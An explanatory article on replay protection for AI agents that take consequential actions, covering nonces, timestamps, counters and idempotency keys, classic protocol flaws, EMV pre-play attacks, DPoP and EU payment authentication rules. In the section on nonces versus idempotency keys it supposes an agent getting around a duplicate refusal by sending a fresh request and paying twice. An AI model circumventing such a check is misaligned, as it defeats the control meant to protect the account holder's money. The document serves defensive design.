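# Replay protection for AI agents: using nonces, timestamps and idempotency keys so that each consequential action has current authorization

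## What is a replayed action, and what is a freshly authorized one?

Replay protection is a group of computer security techniques that keep a message or permission from taking effect more often than the person who issued it intended. Engineers developed it for networks and payment systems, where anyone who records a valid message can send it again. AI agents create a similar problem without an attacker when they repeat their own requests, some of which move money or delete data.

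An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using other software. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the design common to all agents as a loop in which the program takes a user's input and the model produces either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a request to an outside program, with a tool name and arguments. For a payment tool, the arguments might be the payee, the amount and the invoice number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then reads that result along with whatever came before it and proposes the next call. This agent loop can repeat many times before a person looks at anything. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a single turn can include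 hundreds of tool calls.

Most of an agent's tool calls do no harm if they happen twice. A repeated mailbox search, for example, only wastes a little computing power. A consequential action is a tool call with an outside effect that is hard or impossible to undo. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies only calls of roughly this kind, such as payments, sent messages, changed credentials and lasting changes to data. Someone at the company has to decide, as a matter of policy, which calls count as consequential.

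### One invoice and four ways to get it wrong

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a $500 supplier invoice. It reads the invoice and proposes a call to the payment tool. Company policy requires a confirmation, meaning a person's authenticated approval of one displayed action. At 10:00 a manager sees the payee, amount and invoice number on a screen and confirms once. The code around the model sends the request to the bank, the bank pays, and the model receives the bank's reply. This process can go wrong in at least four ways without anyone forging anything.

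The simplest replay is a byte-for-byte copy of the original request. One of the several machines that relay the request to the bank keeps a record of it. A week later, a dishonest employee or a faulty message queue sends the recorded request again, and another $500 leaves the account.

In the next case, the bank pays but its reply gets lost, and the agent's side gives up after waiting thirty seconds. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, notes that after such a timeout the sender cannot tell whether the server finished the job or whether it is safe to try again. The agent tries again and the supplier receives $1,000. Xu and colleagues open their paper with nearly the same story, also about $500. Ordinary programs retry after timeouts too, but agents have further reasons to retry. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a paper on tools for business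 agents, lists ambiguous results and truncation of the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can read at one time. If the line recording the payment falls outside that window, nothing the model can read shows that it paid.

A crash can have the same result. Operators save the agent's state at 10:01, after the manager confirms the payment but before the agent sends it. The agent pays at 10:02, the server fails at 10:05, and the operators restore the copy from 10:01. The restored agent has the manager's confirmation in its context but no record of the payment, so it pays again.

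The last case involves no repetition. The bank's service is down for most of the day, and the agent doesn't compose and send its payment request until 16:00. The supplier cancelled the invoice at noon, so the user's single confirmation has led to a single payment for a debt that no longer exists.

The copy, the retry and the restored agent are all replays, though only the copy fits the traditional definition. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines a replay attack as the malicious or fraudulent repetition of a valid transmission. The retrying agent has no malice and does not even repeat a transmission, since it composes a new request. Writers on agents therefore use a wider notion. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the failure as the reuse of a valid authorization where the system assumes single use, and Xu and colleagues count innocent retries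 and duplicate deliveries among the threats they consider. In this wider sense, a replay is a second use of a genuine message, token or approval that was meant to count once. (A token is a piece of data that a program presents as proof of permission.)

The payment at 16:00 is not a replay, but the manager's permission was out of date by then. An action has fresh authorization if the permission was given for this action, has not been used up or withdrawn, and the facts it was based on are still true. Security engineers usually mean something weaker by "fresh". Shirey defines it as recently generated and not replayed from an earlier interaction, which is a property of data. A retried payment request composed a second ago can be fresh in Shirey's sense even though the bank has already acted on the permission behind it.

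### Five questions for a verifier

Some program has to decide whether the request goes through. It may be the bank's server, or it may be a gateway, which is ordinary program code between the agent and its tools that accepts or refuses each call. Whichever it is, this verifier can ask five questions:

1. Who sent this?
2. Did someone permit exactly this action?
3. Is the message recent?
4. Has anyone already used the permission?
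5. Is the action still wanted?

The invoice example shows why these questions need separate answers. The table gives the true answers for each unwanted payment, though the verifier may not be able to discover them.

| Unwanted payment | Genuine sender? | Exact action permitted? | Message recent? | Permission unused? | Still wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy sent a week later | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
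| Retry after the lost reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payment by the restored agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Payment at 16:00, after the cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A digital signature can settle only the two columns that read "yes" in every row. The sender computes it from the message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it fits the message. Changing one digit of the amount makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows whose key signed the message, which answers the first question. It also answers the second if the manager, or the system that recorded the confirmation, signed a message containing the payee, the amount and the invoice number. A signature on a less specific text, such as an instruction to settle the supplier's account, leaves the amount open.

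A message's signature remains valid after the message has been used. *Protocol Building Blocks*, a chapter of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, illustrates this with a digital check for $100. Alice signs the check, and Bob cashes it but keeps a copy. He takes the copy to the bank the following week, and because the signature is still valid, the bank pays again. Schneier's remedy is to put the date and time inside the signed text and have the bank store them when it pays. The signature stops Bob from altering the date, and the bank detects the copy by checking its stored record. An agent could accidentally defeat this remedy if its software signs each retry anew. The second request would have its own valid signature and date, so a bank that compares dates would find no match.

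Security advice for agents can omit the later questions entirely. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* relays six principles for agent communication from the consultancy Auxiliobits: authentication, authorization, encryption, audit logs, data integrity and zero trust (the rule that no party is trusted merely because it is inside the network). With a good audit log, an accountant could find the second $500 afterwards, but none of the six principles, as the page defines them, covers the age of a message or how many times a permission has been used.

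### Nonces, timestamps, counters and idempotency keys

A nonce is a value used only once. The sender puts a new one in each message, and the verifier refuses any message whose nonce it has seen before. This answers the fourth question, at least for messages, by showing whether this one has already come in. For this to work, the verifier must remember the nonces it has seen. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes an early prepayment electricity meter, common in South Africa, that compared each code only with the one before. A customer who bought two cheap codes could reuse them indefinitely by entering them alternately.

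A timestamp window is how far a message's timestamp may differ from the verifier's clock before the verifier rejects the message. The verifier uses it to answer the third question, whether the message is recent. With a window of five minutes, a copy of the 10:00 request fails at 10:20 but passes at 10:03, so the window alone does not stop a quick replay. The check is also only as good as the synchronization between the machines' clocks, as the textbook chapter *Authentication Protocols* points out. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Needham, 1996) requires the difference between clocks to be much smaller than the maximum age of a valid message.

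A counter is a number that the sender raises with every message. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything at or below it, which answers the fourth question with one stored number in place of a long list. Counters suit a single sender best. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* warns that when an agent, its operator and some other automated process all send from one account, their numbers can collide without anyone attacking. (The paper calls these numbers nonces. Usage is loose here, and Anderson lets a random number, a counter or even a timestamp serve as a nonce.)

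An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that repeats of the request have only one effect. The server uses it to check whether it has already received the request. Under Jena and Dalal's draft, a server that recognizes the key returns the stored result of the first attempt, or an error if that attempt is still running. If the key arrives with different contents, the server refuses the request, so a key used for a $500 payment cannot be reused for a $5,000 one.

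The fourth question was about the permission, but these mechanisms track messages and requests. An agent that has lost track of its first payment may create a second request with a new nonce, the current time, the next counter value and a new idempotency key. That request passes every check, and the agent pays twice on one approval from the manager. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

The fifth question is harder still, because nothing inside the request can answer it. A recent request is poor evidence that the decision behind it still stands. Abadi and Needham make a similar point about encryption keys, which may be old and possibly stolen even if someone used them a moment ago. A request composed at 16:00 may likewise rest on a decision made at 10:00. To learn that the supplier cancelled at noon, the verifier has to look up the invoice, or someone has to ask the manager again.

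### Refusing the second copy or accepting it harmlessly

Nonces and idempotency keys are easily confused because both prevent a second payment when the same request arrives twice. With a nonce, the sender gets a refusal for the second copy, whereas with an idempotency key the receiver accepts the copy but takes no further action.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Some operations are naturally idempotent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* contrasts setting a position to X, which is safe to repeat, with increasing it by X, which changes the position each time. Repeating a $500 payment likewise sends another $500, so the payment needs an idempotency key to be safe to repeat.

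The difference matters when the bank pays an invoice but its reply is lost, and the agent's software sends the identical request again. A bank that uses only nonces refuses the request as a duplicate. No money moves, but the agent still has no receipt. It may tell the manager that the payment failed, or it may try to get around the refusal by sending a new request with a new nonce, which the bank will accept and pay a second time. A bank that honors idempotency keys returns the original result, so the agent learns that the invoice is paid and ends the task.

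A retry needs a new nonce but the same idempotency key. The verifier will reject a message with a reused nonce before reading its contents, and the server will treat a retry with a new idempotency key as another payment. A system that needs both protections therefore needs two separate fields, and a programmer who fills both with the same random number breaks one of the protections.

Harmless acceptance has two weaknesses. Unless the server checks who is asking, it will return a stored result to anyone who presents the key. Jena and Dalal warn that attackers can guess short or predictable keys and collect replies meant for other clients. Keys also expire, by default after 24 hours in *Agent-First Tool API*. The same key then counts as new, so an agent restored from a backup after that period could pay the invoice again with its original key.

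The system's designer must also decide which requests count as the same. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a "timestamp bucket", the time slot in which the request falls. If the contents omit the invoice number, two genuine $500 invoices from one supplier in the same slot get the same key, and the second goes unpaid. If the software recomputes the key for a retry in the next slot, the key changes and the bank pays twice.

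## How do network protocols tell a new message from an old copy?

Most of the known defences against replay date from the late 1970s and the 1980s, when researchers were designing ways for two computers on a network to agree on an encryption key. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) assumed that an intruder could copy, alter or resend any message on the network. They proposed a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages with rules for checking each one. Many later protocols derive from it, although Needham and Schroeder had missed a replay flaw in it.

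### An old key accepted as new

Alice and Bob want to communicate privately over a network but have no key in common. Each of them shares a long-term secret key with a trusted server. The protocol supplies them with a session key, a temporary key for one conversation, in five messages:

1. Alice sends the server her name, Bob's name and a nonce.
2. The server creates a session key K and sends Alice a reply encrypted with her long-term key. The reply contains her nonce, Bob's name, K and a ticket, which consists of K and Alice's name encrypted with Bob's long-term key.
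3. Alice forwards the ticket to Bob, who decrypts it and finds K.
4. Bob encrypts a nonce of his own with K and sends it to Alice.
5. Alice decrypts Bob's nonce, subtracts one, encrypts the result with K and sends it back.

Alice can tell that the server's reply is new because it contains the nonce she just made up. Without that nonce, an intruder could substitute a recording of an earlier reply and get her to reuse an old key. Bob has no such check on the ticket, because nothing in it comes from him. Needham and Schroeder noted that Bob would have to remember every key Alice had ever used to recognise an old one. They added the protocol's last two messages so that he would not have to.

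Those messages protect Bob only if K has stayed secret. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco's *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981) describes what can happen if it hasn't. An intruder records the third message and later obtains K, perhaps by stealing it or by breaking the encryption, however long that takes. The intruder then sends Bob the recorded message. Bob decrypts it, finds K next to Alice's name, and sends a nonce encrypted with K. The intruder decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and returns the correct answer. Bob now thinks he is talking to Alice, who may not be connected at all.

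The final exchange proves that somebody who holds K is present now, but it is no evidence that the server issued K recently. A later note, *Authentication Revisited*, describes the criticism as being that an enemy could keep up the pretence indefinitely. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) mentions a worse case that Bauer, Berson and Feiertag pointed out in 1983. An intruder who steals Alice's long-term key can collect session keys for many of her correspondents and keep using them after Alice has changed her key.

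Denning and Sacco proposed that the server put the time in the ticket so that Bob can refuse an old one. This also made the last two messages unnecessary. In 1987, Needham and Schroeder published a repair that needs no clocks. Bob first gives Alice a nonce, which the server includes in the ticket. This adds two messages to the original five, for a total of seven, compared with three when using timestamps.

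The three-message version still doesn't stop every replay. Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* records an attack that Gavin Lowe published in 1997, in which an intruder immediately resends the third message. The time in the ticket is still recent, so Bob accepts the message twice. Accepting a session key twice may do little damage, but if the message were an order to pay $500, Bob would pay $1,000.

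### Challenges, timestamps and counters

In a challenge-response protocol, the verifier sends a new nonce and accepts only an answer that depends on it. Since nobody could have computed the answer before seeing the nonce, the answer must be recent. The verifier stores each nonce until the answer arrives, then deletes it. Davis, Geer and Ts'o (1996) point out in *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift* that this takes at least one more message than a timestamp protocol. Neither side needs a clock, but both have to be online at the same time.

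That last requirement ruled out challenges for electronic mail, so Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper described a second method for mail. Each mail item has a timestamp, and the recipient keeps a register of the senders and timestamps of items received. The recipient rejects an item if it is already on the register or if its timestamp is more than some interval T in the past. The recipient can delete entries older than T, because the age check rejects any copy of those items.

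Kerberos, a login system that MIT built in the mid-1980s, brought timestamps into wide use. A user's computer obtains a ticket containing a session key, a time and a lifetime. To use a service, it presents the ticket along with the current time encrypted with the session key. The designers allowed clocks to differ by up to five minutes, which would have given an eavesdropper several minutes to resend a captured message. Davis and colleagues explain that Kerberos therefore added a replay cache, where each server lists the encrypted timestamps it has recently received. Burrows and colleagues noted in 1989 that implementations did not always include this check.

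Timestamps also make the clock a target. Davis and colleagues relate Bellovin and Merritt's 1990 criticism that a computer's clock may be wrong when it restarts after a power failure. An attacker who replays the previous day's traffic can then get the computer to accept an old, stolen session key. Only a challenge defeats this attack. Davis and colleagues proposed using one challenge when a machine joins the network and timestamps from then on. The nonce in that challenge can be a simple counter instead of a random number, as long as the same workstation never uses a value twice.

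A third method uses counters. The sender numbers its messages in order, and the receiver rejects any number at or below the highest it has accepted. This rule is too strict for a network that delivers messages out of order, because if message 105 arrives before message 104, the receiver rejects 104 even though it is genuine. IPsec, a set of standards for encrypting internet traffic that many private company networks use, solves this with a sliding window. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and one bit for each of the most recent numbers, usually 64, to mark which have arrived.

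Suppose the highest number is 105 and the window runs from 42 to 105. If message 104 arrives late and its bit is still unset, the receiver accepts it and sets the bit. The receiver then rejects any second copy of 104. It also rejects message 41, even if it is new, because it no longer has a bit for that number. If message 110 arrives, the window moves to 47 through 110. The receiver must verify that a message is genuine before moving the window. Otherwise, a forger could send one enormous number and make the receiver reject all the real messages that follow.

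Counters need no clocks, no extra messages and very little memory per connection. They show the order of messages but not their age. An intruder who intercepts message 106 and holds it back can deliver it hours later, and it will pass if no more than 63 higher-numbered messages have arrived in the meantime. The numbers must also never restart under the same key. With IPsec's basic 32-bit counter, the two sides have to agree on a new key before using about 4.3 billion numbers.

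| Method | What the verifier stores | Clocks | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge and response | Each nonce awaiting an answer | Not needed | At least one |
| Timestamp with nonce memory | Every nonce from the last few minutes | Must roughly agree and resist tampering | None |
| Counter with sliding window | Highest number and about 64 bits per connection | Not needed | None |

Some designs mix these methods. Burrows and colleagues analyse a protocol in which the recipient accepts a timestamp from the server only if it is later than every earlier one. The timestamp therefore also serves as a counter, and the recipient stores one value instead of a list.

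### How long the verifier must remember a nonce

Suppose a server accepts messages whose timestamps are within W seconds of its own clock. If a sender's clock is W seconds fast, a message with timestamp *t* can arrive when the server's clock reads *t* − W. The server will accept that timestamp until its clock reads *t* + W, so it must remember the message's nonce for 2W seconds.

In Kerberos, the default for W is 300 seconds, according to MIT's *Clock Skew*. A server that receives 50 requests a second must then hold up to 50 × 600 = 30,000 nonces. At 16 bytes each, they take up 480 kilobytes, a trivial amount of memory.

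A server that stores each nonce for only W seconds can accept the same request twice. Suppose W is five minutes and an agent's clock runs four minutes fast, so the agent stamps a payment request 10:04 when the server's clock reads 10:00. The server pays, then deletes the nonce at 10:05. The timestamp remains acceptable until 10:09, so a copy of the request that arrives between 10:05 and 10:09 passes both checks, and the server pays again.

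It is easy to make a server discard its record of a message while the message's timestamp is still acceptable. Davis and colleagues describe the Kerberos cache as keeping each timestamp for five minutes, which is long enough only if the sender's clock is not fast. More recently, oid4pay's *DPoP nonces + per-jkt jti replay tables*, an unsigned page of developer documentation, specifies a window of 60 seconds on either side of the server's clock but a memory of only 60 seconds. The memory should last 120 seconds, because a message stamped 60 seconds ahead remains acceptable for that long.

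A server can also keep each nonce until W after the timestamp sent with it. This is always long enough, and when most clocks are accurate it roughly halves the list, to about 15,000 nonces in the example. Needham and Schroeder's mail register works the same way if it counts each entry's age from the entry's timestamp.

Keeping the list complete matters more than its size. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) warns that when several services run under one identity, an intruder may be able to replay a message sent to one service to another, unless the services share a cache of the messages they receive. If a restart erases the server's list, the server has to wait 2W, or ten minutes here, for every message it accepted earlier to expire.

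Kerberos accepts some duplicate requests. Under Neuman's specification, the server that issues tickets must send a valid reply to a request identical to one it has just processed. If the encrypted timestamp is a repeat but the rest of the request has changed, the server should return an error. An idempotency key works similarly. Under the specification, passing all these checks only authenticates the user, and each application must decide separately whether the user may perform the requested action.

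### From "once said" to "believes now"

Burrows and colleagues set out to find the hidden assumptions in such protocols. Their system, which goes by the name of BAN logic after their initials, has rules for what each party may conclude from each message. It uses these symbols, where P is a party and X a statement:

- P |≡ X: P believes X, or is entitled to act as though X is true.
- P |~ X: P once said X, either long ago or just now.
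- #(X): X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it in any message before the current run of the protocol.

When P checks a signature, or decrypts a message with a key that only P and Q hold, P learns only that Q once said X. The nonce-verification rule supplies the next step:

**If P |≡ #(X) and P |≡ (Q |~ X), then P |≡ (Q |≡ X).**

If P believes that X is fresh and that Q once said X, then P may conclude that Q believes X now. This is the only rule in the logic that leads from "once said" to "believes". Another rule makes a whole statement fresh if any part of it is fresh, so a signed message needs only one nonce.

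The rule shows where Bob's reasoning fails in the 1978 protocol. He can conclude from the ticket that the server once certified K as a good key, but not that the certification is still current, because he cannot tell whether anything in the ticket is fresh. The proof works only if Bob assumes that the key is new, and Burrows and colleagues write that the protocol's designers did not realise they were assuming this.

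They found the same kind of error in an early version of the Andrew protocol, which let a client call programs on a server. The client and server exchange nonces in the first three messages. The fourth message delivers a new session key but contains neither of those nonces, so an intruder can replace it with an old fourth message and get the client to accept an old key. Adding the client's nonce to the fourth message fixes the problem. Similarly, a nonce exchanged when an agent logs in does not show that an approval presented later in the session is new.

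In this logic, Burrows and colleagues divide time into the past and the current run, so "now" covers the whole run. They assume that whatever a party believes during a run stays true until it ends. That is reasonable for an exchange that lasts a second. But if a manager confirms an invoice at 10:00 and the same run ends with a payment at 16:00, the assumption still implies that the manager wants to pay, even if the supplier cancelled at noon.

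### One run, one action

BAN logic deals with whether a message is recent, but in Lowe's attack on the Denning-Sacco protocol, the message was recent both times it was accepted. Ruling out the attack requires a limit on how many times a message can be accepted. Lowe's *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) supplied such a requirement by distinguishing two kinds of agreement.

Suppose Bob's server completes a payment protocol, apparently with Alice. Non-injective agreement guarantees that Alice ran the protocol with Bob at some point, and that both sides have the same values for the data that matter, such as the payee and the amount. Injective agreement also guarantees that each run Bob completes corresponds to a different run by Alice.

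Non-injective agreement requires only that if Bob has completed a run with particular data, Alice has started at least one run with that data. *Theory a0n_agree*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, formalises the condition this way for a proof checker. Injective agreement requires that Bob has completed no more runs with that data than Alice has started. If Alice sends one payment order and Bob's server accepts both the order and a copy, Bob has completed two runs but Alice has started only one. This satisfies non-injective agreement but violates injective agreement.

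In *Injective Synchronisation*, Cremers, Mauw and de Vink (2006) describe an electronic car key that sends an encrypted signal to unlock the doors. An intruder cannot forge the signal but can record it and replay it later to open the car. Injectivity rules this out by requiring a separate key press each time the car unlocks. The paper also shows how to check for injectivity by reading the protocol, without counting runs. If messages otherwise arrive as the protocol prescribes, the protocol is injective if it contains a loop in which the verifier sends the other party a message and gets an answer. The car key's one-way signal has no such loop, but adding a challenge from the car would create one.

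Whether injective agreement prevents duplicate payments depends on what R counts. Suppose R counts the agent's requests. If the agent loses track of a payment and starts the protocol again, R and C both rise to 2, so injective agreement holds even though the supplier has been paid twice. To get one payment for each confirmation, a designer would have to make R count the manager's confirmations instead.

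### Early data in TLS 1.3

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Version 1.3, which became a standard in 2018, allows some of that traffic to be sent without replay protection because the protection adds delay. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, the client and the server each contribute new random data to the encryption keys, so a recording of one connection can't be replayed in a later one. The client has to wait for the server's contribution before it can send a request.

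A client that has connected to the same server before can skip this wait. It encrypts its request with a key derived from the earlier session and sends this "early data" with its opening message. Because the server has not yet contributed anything new to the exchange, an intruder can copy both and send them again, and the standard does not guarantee that the server will notice.

Servers can reduce the risk by accepting each resumption ticket only once, or by keeping a record of opening messages received within a set time window. Either way, all the servers that could receive a copy have to share their records. For a site with data centres on several continents, checking a shared record could take longer than the wait that early data avoids. Sites therefore usually restrict early data to requests that are harmless to repeat, such as fetching a page. If a riskier request arrives as early data,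 a web server can reply with the status code 425, "Too Early", and the client sends it again once the connection is fully set up.

An attacker can also exploit the client's own retry. The attacker lets the early data reach one server, blocks the reply, and steers the client to a second server that rejects early data. The client then resends its request over a properly established connection. This second request is a new message, so no check for copies will catch it, and the site may act on both requests. The same can happen when an agent retries after a lost reply.

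### DPoP and the single web request

AI agents and other programs that act for a user on the web often prove their permission with an access token issued under the OAuth standard. An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can use it until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) ties the token to a key pair that belongs to the client, so a stolen token is useless without the client's private key.

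The client sends its access token and a newly signed proof with every request. The proof contains the request's method (such as GET or POST), its web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The server checks the signature against the key tied to the token and checks that the proof is recent. It also checks that the method and address match the request, so a proof made for reading an account balance will not work at the address for making payments.

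The server must also remember the identifiers of recent proofs to stop a thief from resending an entire request. WorkOS, which sells login software, lists this among DPoP's drawbacks. The standard makes the check optional because several servers behind one address may have no shared memory. The server can also require the proof to include a nonce that it issued, which prevents an attacker with brief access to the client's key from preparing proofs for later use. In oid4pay's design, the server rejects the first token request and returns a nonce for the client to include in a second attempt, adding the extra exchange that every challenge requires.

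The DPoP proof does not cover the request body, which usually contains the amount in a payment request. Someone who intercepts a request before it reaches the server could keep the token and the proof, change $500 to $5,000 in the body, and send it on. DPoP relies on TLS to prevent this tampering in transit.

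## How do payment systems stop one approval from being charged twice or altered?

Payment systems usually protect the amount of a payment directly, which a DPoP proof does not do. A chip card computes a code that covers the amount, and European law requires banks to tie a customer's approval to it. Online payment processors also use idempotency keys.

### A chip card payment, step by step

Most chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which developed it in the mid-1990s. The chip holds a secret key that it shares with the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The shop's terminal does not have this key. Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2012), in *Chip and Skim*, set out the steps of a typical British payment. Suppose the manager pays the $500 invoice by card at the supplier's counter:

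1. The terminal reads the card's details and the manager enters a PIN, which in a shop the card itself usually checks.
2. The terminal sends the card the amount, the currency, the date, the results of its own checks and a 32-bit nonce. EMV's name for this nonce is the "unpredictable number".
3. The card adds one to its transaction counter, a 16-bit number that it keeps between payments. It then uses its secret key to compute a cryptogram over the terminal's data and the counter.
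4. The terminal forwards the data and the cryptogram to the issuer.
5. The issuer repeats the computation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. It also checks the counter, the balance, reports of stolen cards and the output of its fraud software.
6. The issuer returns its decision with a cryptogram of its own, which the card verifies. The card then produces a final record for settling the payment.

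The card's cryptogram is a message authentication code. It works like a digital signature, except that the card creates it and the issuer checks it with the same secret key. If someone changes $500 to $5,000 between the terminal and the issuer, the code the issuer computes won't match the card's, and the payment fails.

The counter stops someone from resending an exact copy of the message. The amount and cryptogram in the copy still match, but the issuer rejects the copy because it has already seen that counter value from that card. A card should disable itself after 65,536 transactions, before its counter starts again.

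Like other counters, this one doesn't show when a cryptogram was computed, so one that the card computed yesterday would still pass if nobody had submitted it. The terminal prevents this by sending the card the unpredictable number as a challenge.

The amount, currency and date limit a cryptogram made in advance to one sum on one day, but it may not be limited to one shop. Bond and colleagues point out that Visa's standard format includes the terminal's country but not its identity, so a cryptogram with the right unpredictable number could pass at another terminal in the same country.

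### When the unpredictable number was predictable

The research behind *Chip and Skim* began with a dispute over withdrawals from a cash machine in Majorca on 29 June 2011, which HSBC had refused to refund to a Maltese customer. The bank's log listed the unpredictable number for each transaction. Seventeen of the number's 32 bits never changed, and the other 15 appeared to be a counter that increased every few milliseconds and restarted every three minutes.

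Bond and colleagues then carried out more than 1,000 transactions at 22 cash machines and five shop terminals in their area. Eleven of the cash machines produced numbers in which the same five bits were always zero. That alone does not make a number guessable, because the other 27 bits can still vary. The researchers found no further significant pattern in those machines, but they did find weak generators and classed the numbers from one other cash machine as a counter.

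Anyone who can predict the number can obtain a valid cryptogram from a card ahead of time and use it later. Bond and colleagues call this a "pre-play" attack. They tried it in the laboratory with test cards whose keys they knew. The substitute card's responses were identical to those of the real one, so an issuer looking at its records could not have told the two apart. The test showed that the attack was possible, but not that anyone had used it in Majorca. One bank suggested that malware might have infected that machine.

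The EMV standard had encouraged weak number generators. To pass its conformance test, a terminal only had to produce four different numbers in four consecutive transactions, which a simple counter always does. A counter is enough to detect copies, but showing that an answer is recent also requires a number that nobody could have known earlier.

The issuer cannot easily judge this. It relies on the number, which the terminal generates, and a single value from a counter can look just like a random one. In BAN logic, the issuer can conclude that the card once computed the cryptogram, but not that the unpredictable number is fresh, because the issuer did not choose it. An earlier formal analysis of EMV missed the flaw, partly because its model treated the terminal and the issuer as one party.

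A nonce proves freshness only to a party that knows it was unpredictable, usually because that party generated it. If a gateway lets an agent's software choose the nonce for a manager's approval, the gateway can recognise a second copy of the approval but cannot tell from the nonce when the manager approved.

Better random numbers in terminals would remove the simplest form of the attack but not every form, because the issuer checks the cryptogram against whatever number it receives, and the terminal cannot confirm that its own number arrived unchanged. The standard remedy in protocol design is for the issuer to supply the nonce, but Bond and colleagues expected this to be slow to introduce and costly, since every authorisation would need another exchange of messages.

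They also suggested that issuers refuse any online payment whose counter is lower than the highest already seen from that card. Issuers would then reject a cryptogram obtained in advance once the cardholder had next used the card online. This measure is cheaper, and issuers could adopt it alone, but it does not suit offline payments, which can reach the issuer out of order.

Another obstacle was that shops, their banks and terminal makers would have had to fix the random number generators, but card issuers and cardholders bore the cost of the fraud.

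### Tying a code to the amount and the payee

A card's cryptogram shows the amount the terminal sent to the card, which may differ from the amount the cardholder saw on the screen. European payment law covers both the amount displayed to the payer and the authentication code for remote payments, such as bank transfers from a phone.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for "strong customer authentication". The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A successful check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

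Article 5 of the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any code the bank accepts must match the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to. Changing either one invalidates the code.

The regulation lets banks choose the technology. Its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possible methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The European Banking Authority adds that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code.

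In one possible design, the bank sends the manager's phone the amount, the supplier's account details and a nonce. The phone displays the payment, and once the manager approves it with a fingerprint, the phone signs all three. The bank then compares the signed details with the payment it is about to make, so it can detect if malware on the company's computer changed the account number after the approval. If the malware changes the number before the approval, the phone shows the wrong payee and the manager may notice. This only works if the phone displays the payment accurately, so Article 5 also requires banks to protect the displayed information against tampering.

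The dynamic linking rule in Article 5 mentions the amount and the payee but not the invoice number. If the supplier has sent two $500 invoices and the manager approves one, the agent could put the other invoice's number on the payment. A code linked only to the amount and payee would still be valid.

Batches raise a similar problem. When a payer approves several payments together, the code must be specific to their total and the payees. If a batch pays $500 to one supplier and $300 to another, and someone swaps the amounts, the total and payees stay the same, so a code that meets only the batch rule would still match. The bank would have to catch the swap under its separate duty to protect the integrity of payment details.

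Articles 4 and 5 don't set a maximum age for an unused code either. Article 4's five-minute limit applies to inactivity after a customer logs in to an account. Unless the bank sets its own limit, a code issued at 10:00 could still authorize a payment at 16:00, after the supplier has cancelled the invoice. The regulation also exempts some payments from strong customer authentication.

### The EU's new payment rules

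Article 5 still applied in early December 2026, but the EU was close to adopting a new Payment Services Regulation, which the consultancy PwC (2026) says will govern strong customer authentication. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

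If Parliament approves the regulation, it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest. Most of the accompanying technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after entry into force, so any detailed successor to Article 5 may be more than a year away.

Dynamic linking cannot prevent fraud in which a caller posing as the bank persuades a customer to approve a transfer, because the code matches what the customer saw. The Portugal Brief explains that under the new regulation, the bank will have to refund the full amount if the customer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

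If a fraudster initiates or changes a transaction, the payment provider will be liable for the full amount, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Customers will be able to limit the amount of each transaction or the total for a period. If they raise a limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit will take effect after four hours by default. A limit per period would also cap the loss from software that keeps repeating a payment.

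### Idempotency keys and the lost reply

Card counters and single-use codes do not stop someone from approving the same payment again. Suppose the issuer approves the manager's $500 card payment but its reply never reaches the terminal, so the cashier asks the manager to insert the card again. The card raises its counter and computes a new cryptogram over a new unpredictable number, and the issuer sees a second genuine payment. An idempotency key prevents the double charge if the software attaches the same key to every attempt at one payment.

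Under Jena and Dalal's draft, a matching retry gets the first result, even if that result was an error. The server may compute a fingerprint of each request, such as a checksum, to detect changed contents. It returns error 422 ("Unprocessable Content") if the contents differ and 409 ("Conflict") if the first request is still running.

The draft allows a server to check only selected fields. If those fields leave out the invoice number, and a request to pay a second $500 invoice mistakenly reuses the first invoice's key, the server will return the first invoice's receipt.

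The latest version of Jena and Dalal's draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard. Many payment companies, including Adyen, PayPal, Square and Stripe, already had their own versions of the idea, so the details depend on the provider.

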